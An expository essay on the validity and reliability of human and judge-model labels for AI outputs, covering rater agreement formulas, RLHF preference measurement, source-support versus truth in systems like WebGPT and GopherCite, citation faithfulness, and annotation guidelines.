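Since rho can't exceed 1, a narrow question can give better labels than the broad one only if it is more reliable. The two constructs must also be closely enough related. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent formula for online experiments, in which companies use a quick measurement in place of a slow one.

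Suppose the broad question has a reliability of 0.30, the narrow one has a reliability of 0.70, and the correlation between their constructs, rho, is 0.75. This is above the break-even value of √(0.30/0.70), or 0.65, so the narrow question gives better labels with one rater per answer. Its labels correlate with the broad construct at 0.63, compared with 0.55 for labels from the broad question itself.

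Averaging several raters' labels changes the result, because their random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Putting R_k in place of r for both questions gives:

| Raters per answer | Broad question | Narrow question | Rho needed for the narrow question to win |
|---|---|---|---|
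| 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The two questions nearly tie with two raters, and the broad question is ahead with three. Extra raters help the broad question more because it has more random error to average out. No number of raters can raise the narrow question above 0.75, because that is how well even a perfect measure of the narrow construct correlates with the broad one. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern in their setting, where the better choice shifts from the less noisy measurement to the one better aligned with the goal as experiments get larger.

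Comparing equal numbers of raters slightly disadvantages the narrow question, which is usually quicker to answer. If three narrow labels cost as much as one broad label, a budget for two broad labels would buy six narrow ones, and the narrow question would score higher, 0.72 to 0.68. With a budget for three broad labels or nine narrow ones, the broad question would score higher, 0.75 to 0.73.

A developer can also ask both the broad and the narrow question and combine the answers. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) showed how to do this kind of combining for experiments at Netflix, where customer retention matters most but is hard to measure precisely. He combined retention with a more sensitive proxy, giving retention more weight as the experiment grows. In the worked example, one broad label and one narrow label from different raters, combined with the best weights,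 correlate with the broad construct at 0.72, compared with 0.68 for two labels of the same kind. The combination does better because the broad label captures things the narrow question misses, and the narrow label makes the combined score less noisy.

Developers have to estimate rho because nobody can observe either construct directly. Rho is also an average over a particular set of answers, so the leaflet question might track truth well on ordinary questions but fail on the unusual patients an overseer worries about. Training a model to get good narrow labels also changes its answers, so a correlation measured beforehand may no longer hold.

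### Raters who share a mistake

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters overrate polished writing, a polished but false answer gets too many "true" labels, and adding more raters doesn't fix this. The shared bias also raises the measured reliability, because the raters respond consistently to polish.

Suppose the broad question still has a reliability of 0.30, but half of the consistent variation comes from truth and half from polish, which in this example is unrelated to truth. One rater's label now correlates with truth at √0.15, or 0.39, and the average of an unlimited number of raters at √0.5, or 0.71. If comparing each statement with a source removes the effect of polish, the narrow question keeps its earlier correlations of 0.63 for one rater and 0.75 for an unlimited number. Its labels then correlate more strongly with truth than the broad question's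 for any number of raters.

In general, the broad question's ceiling is the correlation between the construct and whatever its raters consistently respond to. If the narrow question has an equal or higher ceiling and is also more reliable, the broad question will never catch up, however many people answer it. Raters can share biases on narrow questions too. For example, raters comparing an answer with a leaflet might all miss the same subtle mismatch, which would lower the narrow question's ceiling.

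Two groups of raters can each be consistent while responding to very different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyzed ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For coherence, a single crowdworker's scores had a reliability of 0.49, which corresponds to 0.83 for the average of five under the Spearman-Brown formula. The experts' average had a reliability of 0.79. If both groups were measuring the same thing, their averages should have correlated at about 0.81. The actual correlation was 0.04, and it was no higher than 0.07 for the other three qualities.

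More crowdworkers wouldn't have helped. Their scores were reliable, but they depended partly on which news article a summary came from and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written it. System differences accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores and about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. A developer who used the crowd's scores to choose a summarization system would have been choosing almost at random.

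Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and the study can't show why the groups differed. The experts saw each other's first-round scores before rating again, so their errors weren't independent and their reliability is probably inflated. In the first round, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49, so someone choosing between the groups on that agreement alone would have picked the crowd.

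### Should validity come before combining preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues think developers have worked on these problems in the wrong order. Researchers have put great effort into combining raters' preferences, and much less into checking that the responses are preferences at all. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind RLHF: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the responses of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They challenge the first two. Other researchers have challenged the third, arguing that some disagreements reflect real differences in values.

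Ghafouri and colleagues also assume that people readily answer questions on which they have no settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, correlated only weakly. Other people form a preference on the spot, so their choice depends on wording, such as whether a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Still others have stable preferences but interpret words in the question, such as "helpful", differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these problems don't arise in many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. They expect more trouble with abstract or value-laden judgments, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

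The final premise is that these cases need different remedies. A developer should discard or downweight responses from people with no view, improve the wording when preferences depend on it, and rewrite the criteria when raters understand them differently. Only real differences in preference call for methods that represent several points of view. A formula can't distinguish these cases from scores alone, so the developer has to find out which one applies before combining the scores.

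Their data show the first two problems. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In another, raters scored how harmful requests were, and their scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points out of 100 about one time in six. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

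The most obvious objection is that random inconsistency averages out, so a developer doesn't need to know whether a random click came from boredom or from having no opinion. This is correct, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some of the inconsistency is systematic, so averaging wouldn't remove it. In the harmfulness data, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. This suggests a systematic difference, but a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself could have produced some of the pattern.

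A more technical version of the objection is that a statistical model could estimate how noisy each rater and item is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that extra noise parameters don't separate a response with no information about values from one that is informative under a particular wording. They also consider whether raters were careless, and reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. To limit cost, they suggest repeating a small subset of items instead of testing everything. They leave open whether any of this produces better reward models. The abstract on the conference's website, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), claims more modestly that the assumption about preferences "warrants systematic examination".

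The steps may also be harder to separate than they propose, because the method of combining labels helps determine what the result measures. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a small study in Malaysia in which raters could select more than one acceptable response to a prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority of raters supported at least two responses. Keeping only the most popular response would have measured which one had the most support instead of which ones people accept. A developer therefore has to choose the construct and the method of combining labels at the same time.

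Repeating or rewording items can reveal raters whose answers are unstable, but a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every such check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the most important one for someone redesigning a task. Raters who have all been given a clear, easy question will also pass, even if it isn't the question the overseer wanted answered.

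## From "is it true" to "is it supported by the source"

In late 2021 and early 2022, teams at OpenAI, Google Research and DeepMind each published a method in which raters check whether a source supports an AI's answer, instead of working out for themselves whether the answer is true. The teams defined "supported" differently, and none of them measured whether this change made raters agree more often.

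### How WebGPT's raters compared answers

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-only browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained it mostly on questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model saved passages from web pages as it browsed, then wrote an answer that cited them.

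To reduce noise in the labels, the team gave raters a seven-step procedure for comparing two answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
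6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

Each comparison took about ten minutes. Raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. They didn't have to research the facts themselves, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be "difficult and subjective". The truth of a technical or vague claim can be hard to check, but it is fairly easy to write an unambiguous procedure for checking claims against a source.

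The team trained the reward model only on the overall choice in step 7. For most of the project, raters could skip all the other steps on nine out of ten comparisons. The training labels therefore measured overall usefulness, as judged by raters whose instructions listed unsupported information as the first thing to consider.

Two raters agreed on 73% of comparisons, and a rater and a researcher agreed on 74%. A comparison counted as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Under that rule, raters choosing at random would agree at least 50% of the time, so 73% corresponds to a chance-corrected score of at most 0.46.

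Nakano and colleagues write that judging support "improves agreement rates between labelers", but the paper contains no comparison that could show this. The 73% agreement rate is for overall usefulness, and the paper gives no rate for raters who judged accuracy without references. The claim is plausible, but it is the team's reason for choosing the design rather than a result.

The WebGPT team did use a broader question in one of its final evaluations. It removed all citations and had new raters compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers from Reddit. The raters had short instructions to judge which answer was more factually accurate, using a search engine for anything that wasn't obvious. They also judged coherence and overall usefulness, and preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time.

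In another evaluation, raters followed the detailed procedure to compare WebGPT's answers with those of people who had used the same browser. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues considered this result more meaningful, partly because checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Comparing the two percentages can't isolate the effect of changing the question, because the answers WebGPT was compared with also changed.

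### The "according to" test

Google's method measures whether a source supports an answer, and does so separately from the answer's other qualities. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement s attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would accept "According to P, s".

Raters often need the conversation to work out what s means. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the AI replies "he was 25 years old", the statement to test is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports this, although the rater has to do the subtraction.

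The task has two stages. Raters first see the AI's output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they understand everything in the output. Hiding the source stops them from using it to guess what a vague pronoun refers to. If they understand the output, they then see the source and say whether it supports everything in the output. The output fails if even one detail is unsupported. For example, "the subway was first opened in late 1904" fails if the source gives only the year.

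Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that judgment to a separate task. Raters also had to ignore whether the reply was relevant. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model replied with a list of bands. The source supported the list, so the reply passed even though it didn't answer the question.

Nine full-time raters did the work after several rounds of training, with five of them judging each item. Two of the paper's authors also judged 50 items from each of two tasks, first separately and then together, to provide expert labels. Krippendorff's alpha came out as follows:

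| Task | Understandable: among raters | Understandable: raters against experts | Supported: among raters | Supported: raters against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics | 0.60 | – | 0.79 | – |
| News summaries | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | – | 0.74 | – |

Raters agreed with each other fairly well about support, with alphas between the common benchmarks of 0.67 and 0.80. They agreed less with the experts, who were stricter. In one case the answer said that John Mayer had created a charity fund, while the matching sentence in the source called him only "mayer". The raters accepted this as support but the experts didn't, so even a question about support can depend on what the rater already knows.

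Agreement with the experts was worse for news summaries, at slightly below chance, although the raters agreed moderately with each other about which summaries they could understand. The summaries were written like the short bullet points that accompany news articles, and the experts found many of them too vague to understand without the article. Rashkin and colleagues accept the raters' leniency because this stage only determines which items go on to the question about support.

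Raters could also flag an item as impossible to judge, for instance because the source required expert knowledge. The agreement figures leave out these flags, so some of the hardest judgments don't count. Raters never judged whether statements were true, so the study can't show that asking about support raises agreement.

### Why copying scored higher than human writing

Rashkin and colleagues also had raters judge the human-written examples that came with each dataset. In the chats about Wikipedia topics, sources fully supported only 15.6% of the human replies, compared with 92.4% of the best model's. For news summaries, the figures were 54.1% and 99.4%.

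The people who wrote the chat replies were trying to be engaging as well as informative, and could use as much or as little of the Wikipedia text as they liked. One of them wrote "my parents are from kentucky!", which no encyclopedia article could support. The developers of the best-scoring model had built it to stick closely to the text.

The human news summaries came from highlights that journalists had written to go with their articles. The highlights sometimes relied on a photo, a headline or what readers already knew. One said that the English football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article never mentioned. The system that scored 99.4% copied whole sentences from the article, so its summaries were almost certain to be supported by the source.

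Copying deserves its high score when a developer wants summaries that add nothing to the article, but the scores leave out most of what matters to a developer who wants good conversation, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. In the other two tasks, however, the sources supported about as much of the human writing as of the best model's output.

### Supported but not true

DeepMind's GopherCite answered questions and backed each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether an answer was a reasonable reply to the question ("plausible") and whether the quote supported it. Unlike Google's raters, DeepMind's had to consider truth. The quote had to convince them that the whole answer was true, and an answer they knew was false didn't count as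 supported.

On a set of ordinary factual questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues then tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into repeating common misconceptions. When raters saw the quotes, they marked 59.3% of answers as plausible and supported. When they saw the benchmark's lists of right and wrong answers instead, they marked only 22.2% of the same answers as truthful and informative. The underlying model scored 21.2% without citing anything.

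So at least 37% of all the answers passed the narrow test and failed the broad one, even if every truthful and informative answer was also supported. These pass rates also limit how closely the two labels can be related. The highest possible correlation between them is

√((0.222 × 0.407) / (0.593 × 0.778)) = 0.44

By the break-even formula, which is only approximate for yes/no labels, the narrow question would give better labels here only if it were more than five times as reliable as the broad one. TruthfulQA was designed to be a hard case, so the gap is probably much smaller on everyday questions.

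When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. Their instructions mentioned truth but didn't cover slogans or fiction. A rule about these would solve part of the problem. It would only clarify the question, since nobody asking about support wanted to reward answers like "wings".

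Menick and colleagues also describe a deeper problem: some true statements don't appear in any source. If no web page says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, an AI can't support that statement with a quote. It can more easily support a false answer that a rater might accept. When asked how much of their brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because someone had written an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%. The Red Bull question is an imperfect example, since a true answer such as "caffeine" would have been easy to support with a quote.

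Two other examples are clearer. To support the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, an AI would have to list every president's occupations. Somebody would have to count articles to show that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Both statements could follow from facts on the web even if no page states them.

### Five gaps between support and truth

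Support can fail to track what an overseer cares about in at least five ways. The table shows an invented version of each, based on the answer about ibuprofen:

| Gap | Example | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad source | The leaflet gives an outdated dose limit, and the answer repeats it | Yes | No |
| Selective source | The answer says there is no kidney risk and cites the one study that found none, leaving out several that did | Yes | No |
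| True but unsourced | The answer gives the right limit, but the cited page doesn't mention it | No | Yes |
| Fiction read as fact | The answer says the tablets "switch off pain in seconds" and cites an advertisement | Yes | No |
| Citation that did not produce the answer | The AI answers from memory, then cites a leaflet that happens to agree | Yes | Yes |

Bad sources caused errors even in WebGPT, whose raters judged how trustworthy the references were. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, WebGPT answered that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought, and quoted an unreliable website. Still, 54% of its answers on TruthfulQA were true and informative, a much higher share than GopherCite's. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the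 comparison is only weak evidence that judging sources helps. Menick and colleagues point out that a list of approved websites wouldn't be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic.

Selective sourcing is harder to spot because nothing cited is wrong. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the overall evidence. GopherCite's raters saw only a quote and the title of its page, so they couldn't tell whether the next sentence contradicted it. Both teams suggest debate as a remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the answer.

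Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in a test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Some questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", assumed the false belief was true. WebGPT seemed to give more inaccurate answers to these than to neutral or skeptical versions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Correct answers can often lack full support from the sources they cite. The AI startup Oumi tested the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results in late 2025 and again in early 2026. One judge model checked whether an overview was correct, and another checked whether the cited pages supported each sentence. Search Engine Land, which puts the sample at 4,326 searches, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But The Decoder reports that the share of correct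 answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported, calculated from these figures, fell from about 54% to 40%. Measuring only support would have suggested that the overviews were getting worse, even though they were getting more accurate. Google called the method flawed and criticized the benchmark, according to Particle.news' *Study Says Google’s AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*. An overview can also count as unsupported because of one minor detail, so the 56% doesn't mean that most of the links were useless.

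*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in answers about videos, where models had to cite the exact moment that supported each fact. On one dataset, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of questions correctly, but people scored its citations only 24.8 out of 100 for how well they supported its facts. On another dataset, its accuracy was lower, at 60%, but its citation score was higher, at 61.6. The citation scores are rough estimates because they come from only ten responses per dataset.

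Even a correct citation can give a false impression of how the AI reached its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite any document that agrees, and the reader can't tell that citation from a faithful one.

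Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations by Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but never cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

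These results suggest that the model partly looked for matching words. But the two high figures are hard to interpret, because adding the answer to a page on the same topic can make the page look like real support. The study also tested only one model, and it measured reactions to planted phrases, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Unfaithful citations matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the ibuprofen advice is correct, but they matter more to a hospital that expects the AI's answers to change when it updates its leaflets. If the AI was answering from memory, it may keep giving the old advice.

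### How judge models check citations now

Much of this work has moved to judge models, because AI research agents can search hundreds of web pages and write long reports full of citations. The judge model usually starts by labeling which sentences need a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for a sample of sentences from three open-source agents, discards those that don't need one, and checks the rest. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives a zero to any sentence that needs a citation but lacks one.

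The judge model then compares each remaining sentence with its source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a program that pairs sentences with links and downloads the linked pages. The program tests whether each link works, and a judge model decides whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the specific facts.

These methods set different standards for support:

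| Method | What a statement needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | A reliable reference backs it up, or it is common knowledge |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Everything in it follows from the source, whether or not the source is right |
| Menick and colleagues | The quote convinces the rater that the whole answer is true |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Some of its key points come from the cited passage |
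| Onweller and colleagues | The page supports its facts or is consistent with them |

Suppose a statement says the New York subway opened in late 1904, but its source gives only the year. The statement fails Google's test and would probably pass *DEEPRUBRIC*'s, while Onweller and colleagues' judge model could accept or reject it. Percentages of "supported" claims from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same standard.

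Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, including several of the best available in early 2026. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

The paper calls this last measure "factual accuracy", which confuses whether the source supports a claim with whether the claim is true. A claim fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge model is unsure. A score of 39% therefore doesn't mean that 61% of the claims were false. In Google's AI Overviews, for example, most of the correct answers lacked full support from their sources.

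Support also fell when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine accurately. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because the judge model checks a sentence against each of its links separately. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail both checks even though the pages together support it. Models that read more pages may write more sentences like this.

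For the same reason, people and automatic judges can disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 484 experts from 32 fields write questions and judge AI answers to them. They compared the experts' labels with those of a small language model built to detect whether one text follows from another. The experts agreed with 88% of the model's "supported" labels, but the model gave that label to only 38% of the claims that the experts considered supported.

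Some of the claims the model missed combined several sources, and others relied on background knowledge. In one case, a page stated that adding alkalis raises the pH of pool water, and the AI's answer recommended calcium carbonate. The expert, who knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali, accepted the source, but the model rejected it because the page didn't mention that fact. After Malaviya and colleagues trained the model on some of the experts' labels, it recognized 91% of supported claims, and its "supported" labels were right 82% of the time.

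Current judge models are far more capable, but a developer still has to specify how much background knowledge they should use. A judge limited to very little will reject some claims that any chemist would accept. Allowing more lets the judge fill gaps in the source with what it learned in training, so its labels depend partly on that training.

### The case for asking about support

Even experts find it hard to judge whether a claim is true. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, experts judged answers to their own questions in their own fields, but marked only just over half of the claims "definitely correct". They marked many others "probably correct", perhaps because they had little time to check. Ordinary raters would presumably do worse. Nakano and colleagues found that theirs had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

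A judgment about support is also easier to check. Raters who disagree about what an ibuprofen leaflet says can point to a sentence in it, but they may have no shared evidence for deciding whether the drug is safe for a particular patient. An auditor can check the leaflet a year later if the developer has saved the page, and so can a user who wants to know where a claim came from.

Checking whether a source supports a text can also be fairly quick. With practice, Rashkin and colleagues' raters took an average of 73 seconds to judge an answer in a conversation and about four and a half minutes to judge a news summary.

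The best argument for asking only whether a source supports a statement is that this splits a hard judgment into two easier ones. If the source is right and the statement follows from it, the statement must be true. Raters can check whether the statement follows, and a specialist can check the source. The specialist has to check a leaflet only once, even though thousands of answers may cite it. This is why Rashkin and colleagues could tell raters to ignore the quality of the source. They described checking support as "necessary but not sufficient" for ensuring the quality of generated text, and expected other evaluations to cover the rest.

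A statement that doesn't follow from its source may still be true, so a developer should treat "not supported" as "not verified". Counting such statements as false would have penalized more than half of the correct AI Overviews in early 2026. If nobody checks the sources, a "supported" label shows only that the AI repeated them accurately.

Malaviya and colleagues had experts separately rate each claim's support, its factual correctness, and the reliability of its source. In many fields, the experts considered more than 85% of claims probably or definitely correct. But in medicine, about 35% of claims lacked full support, and about 51% had sources that the experts didn't rate as fully reliable. One answer about breast cancer relied on a blog comment. Better reading of the retrieved pages could fix the missing support, but fixing the unreliable sources requires a better search. A single label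 for truth wouldn't have shown the developer which change was needed.

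## Telling raters which interpretation to use

Developers can also keep the question "is this answer correct?" and change the instructions to specify how raters should interpret it. For the ibuprofen answer, raters might be told to assume that the user takes one common blood pressure tablet and no other medicine. Raters who no longer have to guess which tablets the user takes will probably agree more often. But their labels won't show whether the answer is correct for users who take an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic.

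### Reporting a view or applying a standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own view, as a survey would. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one standard set out in the guidelines. Disagreement in descriptive annotation may show that people's beliefs differ, but in prescriptive annotation it is a fault, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear.

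Whether raters should use their own interpretation or a prescribed one depends on the purpose of the labels. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs raters' own views, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs raters to apply that policy. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose labels neither capture the range of people's beliefs nor apply any one of them consistently.

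To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

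The control and prescriptive groups answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines must explain most of the gap between them. The control group was told that hate speech is abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members, but its raters agreed with each other no more than people reporting their own feelings did. These two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views.

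The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose only posts that had split earlier raters two to one. The paper doesn't compare the groups' verdicts post by post. The agreement figures imply that each group used one of the two labels about four fifths of the time, but the groups could still have chosen different posts for each label. So the experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make people agree, but not how far the guidelines move the labels from what people feel is hateful.

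### How one assumption changed "contradiction"

Telling raters which interpretation to use can change what a label such as "contradiction" covers. In natural language inference, raters decide whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if they don't.

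Either rule has odd results. If raters never assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost the only contradictions are between broad general claims. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event could not be both.

Bowman and colleagues avoided the problem in their own dataset, SNLI, by making every pair about a photo. They showed workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three more captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. They didn't explicitly tell workers to assume that both sentences described one scene, but the task implied it.

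Four more raters then labeled about 57,000 of the 570,000 pairs under similar instructions. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall and highest for contradiction, at 0.77. No group worked without the photo setting, so we can't tell how much it added to agreement. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes a later dataset that reached nearly the same agreement on more abstract kinds of text, after its creators had piloted the prompts and discussed them with raters.

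The assumption also changed what "contradiction" meant. One SNLI pair is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five labels were "contradiction" because the raters judged whether both sentences could describe the same photo, even though both could be true at the same time in different places.

Asking raters to assume that two sentences describe the same event makes sense for captions, but developers later used models trained on such labels to check facts, where a claim and a passage may concern different people or events. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia, mostly from pages about something else, and labeled 1,143 pairs themselves. Only 66 were real contradictions. A model trained on SNLI alone found 94% of those,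 but only 8% of the pairs it labeled as contradictions were real ones.

In one example, the claim is that the director Sabbir Khan made his debut in 2001, and the passage says that "he" made his in 2009. An existing model labeled this a contradiction, even though the passage doesn't identify "he".

These error rates are much higher than a fact-checker would see in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only pairs that a similar model had already labeled as entailment or contradiction. The same-scene assumption seems to explain some of the errors, but far from all of them. To test its effect, they removed pairs whose sentences had few words in common from a model's five training datasets, since those labels probably depended on the assumption. The share of neutral pairs the model recognized rose from 54% to 69%, but the share of its predicted contradictions that were correct rose only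 from 16% to 20%.

*PropSegmEnt* (2022), which describes a dataset for comparing whole documents, argues that "contradiction" needs a new definition wherever a shared context can't be assumed. SNLI's definition, which assumes a shared context, caused no problems in SNLI, but it did when people reused the labels and forgot that assumption.

### Psychiatry's explicit criteria

Psychiatrists had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reviewed studies of psychiatric diagnosis and found only fair or poor agreement for most conditions. They argued that an unreliable system of diagnosis can't be valid. Spitzer then led work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria. A diagnosis of a major depressive episode required low mood or loss of interest, plus at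 least four of eight listed symptoms for at least two weeks.

In field trials, the overall kappa for adults' main diagnoses was about 0.7. Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins later argued that the manual's supporters had exaggerated the improvement, partly because the old and new studies weren't comparable.

The dispute over validity has lasted longer. Two clinicians can agree that a patient has four of the symptoms without knowing whether the patient has a disorder. Allan Horwitz and Jerome Wakefield pointed out that the criteria made an exception for grief after a death but not for equally normal sadness after a divorce or job loss. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called reliability the manual's strength and lack of validity its weakness. Defenders could reply that researchers can't study a disorder at all until they agree on which patients have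 it. That is a good reason to adopt explicit criteria provisionally, but not to treat them as the definition of the illness.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Even when a rule is explicit, the labels depend on whether raters judge the rule or the facts it mentions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four fictional codes of conduct. An item broke a code if it had any one of three features:

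| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations when computed from features |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Apartment dogs | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender and the like; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

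For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labeled each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition, raters said whether each feature was present and never saw the code. The researchers then applied the code for them, so that one "yes" made a violation. In the normative condition, raters read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their verdict. (Here "descriptive" means reporting facts about the item, whereas Röttger and colleagues use it for reporting a personal view.)

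The violation rate was higher in all four settings when the researchers computed it from features, although both methods should logically give the same verdicts. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual forum comments and 37.8% of meals. It was significant for 63% of the meals whose descriptive labels had split raters at least 80–20.

A lack of context among the people judging features doesn't seem to explain the gap. A skirt can be short for an office and not for a party, but the gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition that told raters about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. It also didn't depend on whether the question asked about "violation" or "compliance", or on whether raters gave their verdict before or after marking the features.

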